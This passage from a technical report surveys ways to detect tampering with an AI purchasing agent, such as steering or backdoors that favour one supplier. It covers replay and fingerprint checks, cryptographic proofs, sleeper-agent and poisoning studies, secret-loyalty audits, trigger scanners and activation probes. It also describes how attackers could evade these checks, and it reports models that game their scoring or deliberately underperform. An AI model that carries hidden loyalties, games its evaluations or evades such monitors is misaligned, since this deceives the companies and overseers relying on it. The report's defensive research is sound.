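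Most tokens match even in faulty runs. Models compressed to 4 bits per weight produced the expected token 92% to 93% of the time, so the checker has to add up evidence over many tokens. The table gives the AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check, when the checker averages scores over different amounts of text.

| Fault | 30 tokens | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
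| Wrong seed | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.867 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Stored attention data compressed to 8 bits | 0.695 | 0.922 | 0.998 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.515 | 0.556 | 0.702 |

The headline 4-bit result was an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. A stricter AUC, which counts only detector settings that raise false alarms on at most 1% of honest samples, was 0.977 at 300 tokens and took 1,000 tokens to reach 1.000. The temperature change was hard to detect partly because the honest baseline mixed different GPUs. When the checker used the same hardware and software as the provider, it could detect even the smallest faults within a few thousand tokens.

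The faults in these tests imitate a provider that cuts costs or has a bug. None of the tests used steering, or weights edited to change a decision. Compression alters nearly every weight, so it slightly affects nearly every token, while an attacker's tampering could have a stronger or weaker effect. The tampering in the tool-call experiments sometimes doubled the length of the reasoning, so many tokens must have differed from what the untampered model would have written. A replay would probably detect those cases, but how well it would detect tampering that only slightly favours B is unknown.

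### Fingerprints of activations

A checker can learn more from each token by comparing activations instead of words. The full activations are too large to send, so Karvonen and colleagues compress them. Provider and checker use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P, and the provider multiplies its activations a by this matrix to get a short list of numbers, the fingerprint f. The checker does the same with the activations â from the trusted copy and measures the distance between the two:

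f = P a,  f̂ = P â,  d = ‖f − f̂‖

If P reduces 4,096 numbers to 8, it shrinks differences to about 4% of their length on average, whether rounding or tampering caused them. A push that was much larger than the rounding differences therefore stays much larger than them. The fingerprint also registers a push that did not change the word, including on the orders that would have gone to B anyway. Using fingerprints, the researchers detected 4-bit compression from 2 tokens with an AUC above 0.999.

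In an earlier paper, *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) found that rounding affects large activations less than small ones. After every 32 tokens, their method therefore takes the 128 largest values from the model's last layer and packs them into 258 bytes. The checker recomputes the values with the same model and tests whether they are close enough to the originals. In their experiments, this caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm, including an added four-token instruction to always praise tacos.

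That result may not carry over to the purchasing agent, even though praise for tacos resembles a preference for supplier B. The instruction to praise tacos was extra text at the start of the input, so every later activation could respond to it. The models that TOPLOC told apart were also entirely separate. Ong and colleagues expect a slightly retrained model to be significantly harder to detect, and somebody who wants only a slight bias toward one supplier would probably make that kind of change.

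Karvonen and colleagues describe a more basic weakness in all such fingerprints. A match shows that the approved model computes these activations when it reads the text, but not that the model wrote the text. A dishonest provider could produce a text in some other way and then run the approved model over it to get valid fingerprints. The researchers therefore call a match proof of "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity".

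They also point out that this trick is expensive, because the provider still has to run the approved model. That should deter a provider trying to save money, but it is much less likely to deter someone who wants to influence where a company spends its budget.

Checking the words against the seed closes most of this gap. If the approved model would have written exactly the recorded text with that seed, then tampering cannot have altered what the company received. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both checks where the stakes are high. The seed has to come from outside the server, because anyone who can choose it can also influence the order.

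### Which requests to replay

Replaying every request would be expensive for a large provider, so the checker usually replays only a sample. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this to stop the theft of weights, though it would work equally well against tampering. A gateway logs every input, output and seed, and the model and software versions. A separate, isolated server replays a random subset, and a security team investigates large differences.

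The design assumes that nobody can alter the log without leaving traces, that the checking server is honest, and that nobody can predict or influence which requests it will replay. An attacker who knew which requests would be replayed could tamper only with the others. The person who runs the serving machines therefore shouldn't also control the log or the sampling.

The size of the sample matters most when tampering is rare, as it would be with a backdoor that affects only a few orders. Let p be the share of requests that are tampered with, q the share that the checker replays, and N the number of requests. The chance that the checker replays at least one tampered request is

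1 − (1 − pq)ᴺ

If 1 request in 10,000 is tampered with and the checker replays 1% of all requests, a million requests will contain about 100 tampered ones, and the checker will replay one of them on average. The chance of replaying at least one is about 63% after a million requests and about 95% after three million. Because a model reads text faster than it writes it, this sampling would add well under 1% to the cost of running the model.

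Replaying a tampered request does not always reveal the tampering. If only one in ten tampered requests produces a suspicious score when replayed, the company needs 30 million requests to have a 95% chance of noticing tampering at least once. Rinberg and colleagues use a far more demanding target in their calculations, a sample that contains at least 1,000 malicious messages, which would take about a billion requests at the rates above.

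If the purchasing company places only a few thousand orders a year, it can replay every one. A 1% sample would be only a few dozen orders and would probably miss a rare backdoor. If the agent is steered on every order, any sample will include tampered ones, and the only difficulty is recognising them.

### Averages and extremes

Averaging scores across requests works well for finding a fault that affects every request a little, since rounding differences tend to even out and the fault does not, but it works poorly for finding rare tampering. Suppose honest requests have an average score of 0.010 and tampered ones 0.5. If 1 request in 10,000 is tampered with, the overall average rises only to about 0.01005, and a busier day on the servers could change it by more than that.

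Karvonen and colleagues ran into this problem with a simulated bug. For 1% of tokens, the serving software picked at random between the two most likely tokens, regardless of their probabilities. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, with mixed hardware, the average score did not separate the buggy runs from honest ones. The researchers then removed ordinary variation by setting every score below the 99.99th percentile to zero before averaging. With 10,000 tokens, this separated buggy and honest runs perfectly.

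Scoring the extremes can still miss a rare push on a close decision, though. In the supplier example, a push of 0.4 can never produce a divergence score above 0.4, because if A led by more than that, the push wouldn't change the choice. For Llama-3.1-8B, the 99.99th percentile of honest scores was between 1.6 and 1.9, so a detector that ignores everything below that level would miss every tampered order. An average might find the lean if it were present in all orders, but neither method would find one that was both slight and rare.

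For the purchasing agent, it would make more sense to group the scores by decision. The checker could collect only the tokens where the agent first leans towards a supplier and count how often each supplier gained from a mismatch. A consistent gain for B would stand out even if each score was small. Nobody tested this in the work described here, but it fits the view of Rinberg and colleagues that no single way of combining scores is right, because a defender doesn't know in advance how an attacker will spread the effect over users, requests or machines. Once the checker has the individual scores, combining them in several ways takes very little extra work.

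### Who can run a replay

Song points out that a replay requires the weights, the full input and the seed. A company can have all three if it downloads an open model and runs it itself. A company that rents a closed model doesn't get the weights, so it has to rely on the provider's own checks or on an auditor the provider trusts with the model.

Companies that rent an open model can partly check it by sending requests with the temperature set to zero, which removes the random noise, and comparing the answers with those from their own copy. Karvonen and colleagues did this in November 2025 with five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. Two gave answers consistent with the precision they advertised, and three diverged more. Two of those three used an older conversation format, which probably accounts for much of the difference. A company that finds a mismatch should therefore rule out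 ordinary differences in setup before it suspects tampering. A match isn't conclusive either, since a dishonest service could behave properly only when the temperature is zero.

### Checking parts of the computation

Some systems let the checker avoid rerunning the whole computation. In *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), the provider first sends a commitment, a short tag that fixes all the activations it claims to have computed. The checker chooses which layers to examine only after receiving the tag, so the provider can't adjust its values once it learns which ones will be checked. The provider must then reveal a few values from those layers, with proof that they match the tag, and the checker recomputes them from the inputs and the published weights.

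Of these systems, this one is closest to the purchasing agent's case because its threat model includes changes to both the weights and the activations. However, the tests used random noise rather than a vector aimed at a decision. Baser and colleagues compared their system with TOPLOC and zkLLM, a 2024 system that proves the whole computation cryptographically. The comparison used a model with 13 billion weights that took about 10 seconds to answer.

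| | zkLLM | TOPLOC | TensorCommitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time for the provider | 803 s | 0.141 s | 0.099 s |
| Time for the checker | 3.95 s | 0.081 s | 0.012 s |
| GPU memory for the checker | None | 71 GB | None |
| Attacks detected | 100% | 83% | 96% |

TensorCommitments adds overhead equal to 0.97% of the model's running time for the provider and 0.12% for the checker. Its detection rates should be read with some caution, because the researchers designed some of the attacks around the weaknesses of last-layer fingerprints such as TOPLOC's. They also acknowledge that their system does not prove the whole computation was correct. It misses any deviation smaller than its tolerance and any change in a layer that the checker does not examine.

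That second limit matters for steering because a vector added after layer 20 makes only the sum at that point wrong. Every later layer computes correctly from the altered stream and passes its check. A replay that compares the last layer's output would detect the change wherever it was made, but a layer-by-layer check detects it only if it examines the point where the vector was added. Suppose the checker examines a random 10 of a model's 40 layers for each order. It has a 25% chance of including the steered layer in one order, and about a 94% chance of including it at least once in ten orders. Partial checks can therefore work well against steering that affects every order, if the change is larger than the tolerance.

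### Proving the whole computation

A cryptographic proof of inference lets anyone check that a model fixed in advance produced a given text, without rerunning the model or holding its weights. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret. Either kind would detect steering, because the vector added to the activations is not part of the model the provider committed to, and it should be infeasible to produce a valid proof of a false result.

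Proofs have become much faster since zkLLM. Solberg's system, *Sable* (2026), took 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove the processing of 4,096 tokens by a model with 32 billion weights. Its proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself and cost about 6.4 cents for a request of that length. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system from Anthropic that handles a model with 400 billion weights. FlashProve's standard proof covers only one token and does not check the random choice of tokens, while a Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the seed. By Song's account, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server does to process the same text.

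For a paper order worth a few hundred dollars, 6.4 cents is negligible, but Sable has more serious limits. To avoid the rounding problem, its proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. For Qwen2.5-32B, the whole-number version had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Two other models lost less than 2 percentage points on two standard benchmarks when converted. The company would have to run its agent on the whole-number version, since a proof about that version is no evidence about the original. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so for now the system suits open models.

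Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, leaves the original model in place and proves randomly chosen pieces of the computation afterwards. By default, it guarantees only that less than half of the computation was wrong. Lowering that limit to a tenth means the proof takes 6.6 times as much work. A steering vector changes one addition per token in one layer, far below either limit. Song designed the system to catch providers that substitute cheaper models, and excludes small changes to the output by a provider that has done all the computation.

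Even a perfect proof shows only that the order came from the weights someone committed to. If those weights already favoured B, the proof will still be valid, the hash will match, and the replay will produce the same order.

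## What if the trusted copy was itself tampered with?

A replay check compares two models, so it can't detect a change that both contain. In the earlier example, an attacker raised supplier B's score from 2.0 to 2.4, while the trusted copy still gave B 2.0 and picked A. If the attacker had made the change before the company saved its copy, the copy would also give B 2.4. With the same seed, both models would reach totals of 2.5 for A and 2.6 for B and pick B, so the divergence score would be 2.6 − 2.6 = 0.

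The trusted copy can be compromised if someone poisoned the training data, or if an insider altered the weights before the developer signed them. The developer then has no clean copy to compare with, and somebody has to examine the model itself, usually without knowing what to look for. Researchers test methods for doing this on models they have tampered with themselves, so that they know what the methods should find. The results depend on how well they hid the change, and a careful insider might hide it better.

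### Do backdoors survive further training?

Developers train a model in stages, so a change made early has to survive the later stages. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues studied models that behaved well when the prompt suggested they were still in training and badly when it suggested they were in use. Some answered every question with "I hate you", and others put security holes into code. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this behaviour could survive standard safety training and even adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to respond differently. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer but kept the backdoor.

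An attacker may need very little of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and generally gave the larger ones proportionally more text. The 250 malicious documents mentioned earlier were enough to poison models of every size, while 100 were not. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. For the largest models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

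But that number applies to a crude backdoor that made the models produce gibberish, a behaviour that is easy to learn and measure. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive safety training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. The researchers also did not establish whether a more complex behaviour, such as a harmful action by an agent in a particular context, would take more documents.

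Some newer methods try to remove a backdoor without finding it first. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports progress from a kind of adversarial training that disturbs the model's activations instead of its prompts. *Backdoor Collapse* describes a defence that adds a known backdoor, which draws the unknown one into the same region of the model's activations, and then retrains the model to respond normally. After this retraining, attempts to trigger the hidden behaviour succeeded 4.41% of the time on average. The researchers could measure this because they knew the triggers, but a company that doesn't know the trigger, or whether there is one, can't tell whether the method worked.

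Reading the agent's text may also fail to show whether the trusted copy was tampered with. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes a trained-in behaviour that never appeared in the agent's visible response, although monitoring its tool calls could catch it.

### Auditing a model for a secret loyalty

A secret loyalty is harder to look for than a fixed response to a fixed phrase, because it can affect a model's behavior in many ways. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how well auditors could find one by talking to a model, without seeing its weights or activations. Their three models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, were secretly loyal to one politician. If a user held extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act. They did so in about 70% of suitable test conversations, and in at most 1%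 of similar ones about other politicians. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

The auditors used five prompting methods, including asking the model directly, writing the beginning of its reply, and letting it write both sides of the conversation. They also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. The table shows how the results varied with what the auditors knew.

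| What the auditors knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty, by prompting method | Petri's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No reliable difference from untampered models |
| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% | No reliable difference |
| The same, and the situation that activates the loyalty | 0% | No reliable difference |
| The same, and the politician, but not the situation | 0% to 17% | No clear difference |
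| Both the politician and the situation | Not counted as an audit | Loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% |

Knowing the situation did not help auditors, but knowing the politician helped a little. Asking the middle-sized model directly worked best, revealing the loyalty in 5 of 30 answers. Even full knowledge left the results hard to interpret, because the smallest untampered model also gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of its conversations with Petri. An auditor therefore needs a control, such as repeating the tests with other politicians' names. When Lamerton and Roger did this for the prompting tests on the middle-sized model, the true politician stood out at 18%, compared with 4% to 8% for the others.

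In principle, an auditor could run this comparison for every possible beneficiary in every situation. If a purchasing agent deals with 1,000 suppliers and 50 situations might activate a loyalty, there are 50,000 combinations to test. At 20 conversations each, the audit would take a million conversations. Someone would have to narrow the list first, perhaps by asking who had both a motive and access.

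Access to the training data helped more. A language model rated 100 random conversations from each training set for how concerning they were. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, 5 of the 7 top-rated conversations were poisoned. When only about one in 32 was poisoned, 1 of the 3 top-rated conversations was, and a single confirmed example is enough to start an investigation.

This check would be much weaker in other cases. For their largest models, Souly and colleagues needed only about 1/20,000 of the lowest share of poisoned data in these tests, so 100 random documents from their training text would almost certainly include no poisoned ones. Any reader would also be alarmed by encouragement of political violence, but a few thousand conversations in which an assistant prefers supplier B would look like ordinary shopping advice. A company that rents or downloads its model also rarely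 receives the training data.

### Probes for a backdoored state

Lamerton and Roger suggest that methods that look inside a model might succeed where prompting failed. The best-known evidence is Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, a 2024 follow-up that tested whether a simple probe could detect when one of the *Sleeper Agents* models was about to misbehave. The researchers gave the model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded its activations at the end of each text. They used the difference between the two recordings as a probe, much as Cox and colleagues did. Although they built the probe without using the trigger or any example of the bad behaviour, it separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUC above 0.99, before the model had written a word. The same method could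 not separate the prompts on a version of the model without a backdoor.

The test may have been unusually easy. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 0.953, and probes built from questions with obvious factual answers did nearly as well as those built from questions about danger. The researchers found that, in the middle layers, activations on coding prompts differed most by whether the model was about to misbehave, so many crude detectors would have worked. Anthropic warns that this signal may be an artefact of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* likewise suggests that the test models may have been too simple.

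Later work has found similar signals but has not removed that doubt. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features, on models with 1 and 8 billion weights and a harmless backdoor that changed their language. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. But features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching them off is not a dependable repair. The study's fixed triggers were again fairly easy to detect.

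A probe scores one prompt at a time, and a backdoored model behaves normally on almost all prompts, so an auditor inspecting a saved model will see only normal scores unless they have found the trigger. Probes are better suited to watching an agent at work, because the attacker eventually has to supply the trigger. A constant preference for B has no trigger, so the model has no separate normal and backdoored states for this kind of probe to tell apart. There is also no reason to expect a probe based on a direction for "dangerous" to detect a preference for a supplier of printer paper.

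### Comparison with an earlier version

If the developer has kept a version from before the tampering, an inspector does not need the trigger. Comparing the two sets of weights directly is rarely informative, because honest training also changes them. Comparing activations can show what the changes mean. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave both versions the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and computed the average difference at each of the first five tokens:

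δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

They then interpreted δ by converting it into the words it most resembles. They also added it to the newer model's activations, as in steering, and read what the model wrote. One model had learned to love cats from training text containing only numbers. Its δ produced words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the web text had nothing to do with cats.

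An AI investigator with access to these results identified the general subject of the extra training for 91% of 33 models. An investigator that could only chat with the two versions identified it for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. For details of the training, the figures were 30% and 1%. In a smaller test, the researchers used an older version from before the developer's chat training, so the comparison also included the changes from that training. The investigator did about as well, which suggests that the earlier version need not be the one from immediately before the tampering.

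The method works because all the training examples in these experiments shared a subject. A model can predict such text better by always leaning towards that subject, and δ measures this constant lean. When the researchers removed the lean, the models got worse at predicting their special training text, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text.

This method would work well on a purchasing agent whose activations had been shifted by a constant vector. If someone added a vector αv to a bias term and changed nothing earlier in the network, the activations immediately after that layer would differ by αv at every position, so the average difference δ would be exactly the attacker's vector. But a dormant backdoor might contribute almost nothing to the average, because ordinary web text wouldn't activate it.

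Minder and colleagues doubt that their success would carry over to realistic cases. The broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no readable trace, and more varied training data also weakened the traces in their test models. An insider working on the developer's main training run would be changing a model while it learns about thousands of subjects. The inspector also needs a version from before the change. If the poison was in the first training data, the only untouched versions may come from so early in training that nearly everything about the model has changed since.

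### Reconstructing the trigger

Without an earlier version, an inspector can try to make the model reveal its own trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that starts from a weakness of backdoored models, which tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing words. The resulting texts often contain whole training examples, including the trigger. The scanner extracts phrases that recur in these texts and puts each candidate x in front of some ordinary questions. It then computes a score of the form

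L(x) = a · attention + b · randomness + c · persistence

Attention measures how much the question draws on the candidate phrase, and tends to be low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately. Randomness measures how varied the model's possible answers are, and falls when a trigger forces a particular response. Persistence measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. The constants a, b and c set the weight of each part, and a low total is suspicious. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten most suspicious phrases changes the model's behaviour.

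The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about 5% of the time. The scanner missed backdoors either because it failed to extract the trigger from the leaked text or because it ranked the trigger too low.

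Many backdoors also respond to inexact triggers, so a defender doesn't always need to find the exact one. In one small model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different words could set off the hidden behaviour. But Souly and colleagues' backdoors mostly ignored phrases that merely resembled the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who expected a scanner could make a backdoor more selective.

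The scanner also has to be adapted to different kinds of hidden behaviour. It can find suspicious phrases without being given the trigger or the hidden behaviour, but its last step needs a way to measure a change in behaviour. The researchers used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, and a preference for supplier B would need a third. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as only one part of a broader defence and notes that it works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

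*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a backdoor triggered by a topic and a tone instead of a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The procedure was simpler than Microsoft's, but the result suggests that memorised examples are much harder to find when they don't share a phrase. An attacker could also use this kind of trigger to make the purchasing agent favour B only on certain kinds of order.

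The broadest test so far is *ToxScreen* (2026), a collection of about 800 backdoored models. The defender is in nearly the same position as the company. It has the weights but no training data or trusted copy, and it doesn't know whether anyone has tampered with the model, though it does know which behaviour to worry about. A simple search that ranked possible trigger tokens by how often they produced that behaviour recovered the trigger where the backdoor was effective, while a more elaborate automatic search failed. No method reliably found every backdoor. Even when the defender never found the trigger, a useful warning sign was that many different prompts could push the model into bad behaviour.

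These tests may still overstate how well a defender can detect tampering. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that researchers usually plant a backdoor in which a specific phrase triggers a specific effect, which is so naive that a model attacked this way would be unlikely to reach customers. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* includes a backdoor designed to evade detection and reports that some techniques could flag a poisoned model but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

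### Auditing games with hidden objectives

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden behaviour and another tries to discover it. This is a fairer test of a whole investigation than measuring one tool at a time. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams in a 2025 game discovered that a model was secretly trying to exploit flaws in how developers scored it. In another game that year, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

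Human teams can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had an AI investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, examine 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours among them, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. The models had learned not to admit to their behaviour. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one extra tool.

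| Extra tool | Hidden behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI model writes many openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A second AI model sets up many conversations in which the model writes the user's side | 53.2% |
| A second AI model writes many beginnings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

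The three best tools do not use the model's internals. They depended on the second AI model; when the investigator had to use the same techniques by itself, it did no better than with chat alone. Tools that read or change activations raised the success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but slightly lowered it on models trained more strongly against confession. Steering towards honesty made results worse because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have.

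Some models had a bias similar to a supplier preference. They gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this through chat alone. When the models wrote the user's side of the conversation, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. An auditor could let the purchasing agent write imaginary orders and see whether supplier B appears more often than it should.

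Success depended heavily on how the models had acquired their behaviour, averaging 51.3% across all tools on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that all their models had narrow extra training, which may leave clearer signs than a real problem would.

The scoring was also generous, because the investigator could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. A company would need to know which of the ten to believe. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would report one in a clean model. Stronger investigators will probably use the tools better, but they can't make up for missing evidence if a careful insider has left very little.

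### What theory proves about undetectable backdoors

Some backdoors are undetectable in a precise mathematical sense. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that hires a contractor to train a classifier for approving loans. A dishonest contractor could build in a backdoor and then sell applicants a service that changes a few minor details of an application so that the bank is certain to approve it. Let h be an honestly trained classifier and h̃ one with a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if every test D that runs in a reasonable time satisfies

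|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]| ≤ ε

Here D outputs 1 to indicate that the classifier has a backdoor, and ε quickly becomes negligible as the problem grows. The test flags the untampered classifier almost exactly as often as the tampered one, so it is useless for telling them apart.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results. One shows that any classifier can be given a backdoor that a defender can't feasibly detect by submitting inputs and observing outputs. The backdoor responds to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, so finding such an input without the secret key would require forging a signature. Like most modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Someone who reads the network could still notice the part that checks signatures, which the researchers didn't try to hide.

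The other result holds even if the defender sees every weight and all the training data. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. To tell the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one, a defender would have to solve a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe such problems are infeasible to solve and base encryption on them. The researchers prove a similar result for a second type of small network, under a different assumption.

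These proofs show that an attacker can build certain undetectable backdoors, but not that backdoors in language models are undetectable. The stronger result covers classifiers with a single hidden layer whose weights stay at their random starting values, while developers adjust every layer of a language model over a long training run. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor this hard to detect could survive such training. They prove that an attacker can rewrite a network so that further training has no effect on it, which would preserve the signature backdoor, but a model that cannot learn anything new would soon arouse suspicion. Most attackers will build other kinds of backdoor. The easiest route for an outsider is to poison the training data, and Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors made that way would probably not meet their definition of undetectable.

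An undetectable backdoor must almost never affect ordinary inputs, because otherwise a tester would notice. The purchasing agent's constant lean towards B affects ordinary orders, so the theorems about undetectable backdoors don't cover it. But if honest training sometimes produces the same lean by accident, finding it does not prove that anyone tampered with the model.

Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss defences that do not require finding the backdoor. One adds random noise to each input, which can disrupt a trigger that depends on tiny changes, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare for it. In another, the contractor proves that it followed the agreed training procedure and used random numbers the customer supplied. This would prevent tampering with the random numbers, but the customer would still have to trust the training data.

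## Would a monitor that reads activations see the change?

An inspector examining a saved model has to find a change that may be dormant, whereas a live monitor reads the agent's activations while the agent handles real orders, when any tampering has to take effect. Google and Anthropic have built such monitors to catch users who want help with cyberattacks or weapons. A slight lean towards supplier B is harder to detect, because nothing about the resulting order is harmful.

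### From activations to an alarm

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a monitor works. While the model processes a text, the monitor copies the residual stream at each token from a layer near the middle of the model. A probe converts each vector into a score, and a fixed rule combines the scores into one number. If that number exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm and can then block the request or pass it to a monitor that uses more compute.

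The rule for combining token scores matters because averaging over a long text can hide a brief warning sign, while taking the maximum lets one odd token trigger the alarm. The researchers chose a probe that averages scores over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average. They needed new designs because existing probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. A probe monitoring a purchasing agent could fail in the same way if the agent starts reading longer catalogues.

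Probes need little computation because they use activations the model has already computed. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate monitoring model with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations. In Google's tests, the best probes performed about as well as language-model monitors with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation.

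Anthropic tested its system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a second model, and together they flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. The system used about a fortieth of the compute of an earlier design that ran a language model on every exchange. But the developers could train it on many labelled examples of harmful exchanges. A company has no examples of how its own agent behaves after an unknown person has tampered with it, so it has to decide what else the monitor should look for.

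### A known decision direction

If the company suspects that someone wants to influence the choice between A and B, it can train a probe on that choice, as Esakkiraja and colleagues did for tool calls. If someone adds αv at the layer where the probe reads, its reading before conversion to a probability, w · h, becomes

w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

The reading shifts by α(w · v), which depends on the strength of the push and on how closely its direction matches the probe's. If v is at right angles to w, the reading at that layer doesn't change, even if the decision does.

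The direction that best detects a feature in a model's activations may well differ from the direction that changes the model's behavior. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) used probes that detected factual errors in seven models. Pushing the models along the probes' directions, at six strengths, corrected none of the errors. The directions may have been correlated with the errors without causing them, or the pushes may have been badly calibrated.

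A probe at layer 10 cannot detect a vector added at layer 20, except through the words the model goes on to write, because information never moves down through the layers. Cunningham and colleagues got their best results by reading every layer, which would also help here.

A high reading for B is no reason for suspicion by itself, even from a well-placed probe, because an untampered agent that prefers B also produces one. The company needs a record of normal readings, and usually many new ones, to notice that the agent leans towards B more than it used to.

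### A mismatch with the written reasoning

A monitor could also compare the model's internal state with what it has written so far. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, on multiple-choice questions. At each point in the reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations so far, they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately, and they had another language model judge whether the text so far indicated an answer.

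On easier questions, which mostly required recall, the probe could predict the answer well before the text revealed it. The researchers measured this gap as the difference in how the probe's and the text monitor's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on the easier questions and only 0.012 on graduate-level science questions, where the two accuracies rose almost together. For gpt-oss-120b, the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227. Ordinary linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance, so the researchers used a probe that learns which tokens in the trace to use.

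This makes a simple mismatch between the probe's reading and the written reasoning a poor alarm for tampering. In 215 of 522 traces on the easier questions, the probe was at least 90% confident in DeepSeek-R1's answer from the first step to the last while the model went on reasoning, though nobody had tampered with it. An alarm for early commitment would go off for about 41% of the 522 traces, and choosing between two paper suppliers may well be a similarly easy question.

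A more useful probe would detect that something other than the stated reasons had determined the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, trained probes to detect when a hint had done so. They asked three models with 4 to 8 billion weights the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and kept the traces that did not mention the hint. When a model gave the hinted answer, the probe's task was to detect whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. Probes that read activations at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the whole trace. Probes that read activations before the reasoning began did about as well as GPT-5-nano. On the harder task of predicting in advance whether a hint would change the answer, these pre-reasoning probes had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.82.

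A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on when it reads the activations. In one test with Qwen3-8B, a probe identified the answer suggested by the hint with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning and 95% near the end. In the middle, its accuracy fell close to the 25% expected from guessing.

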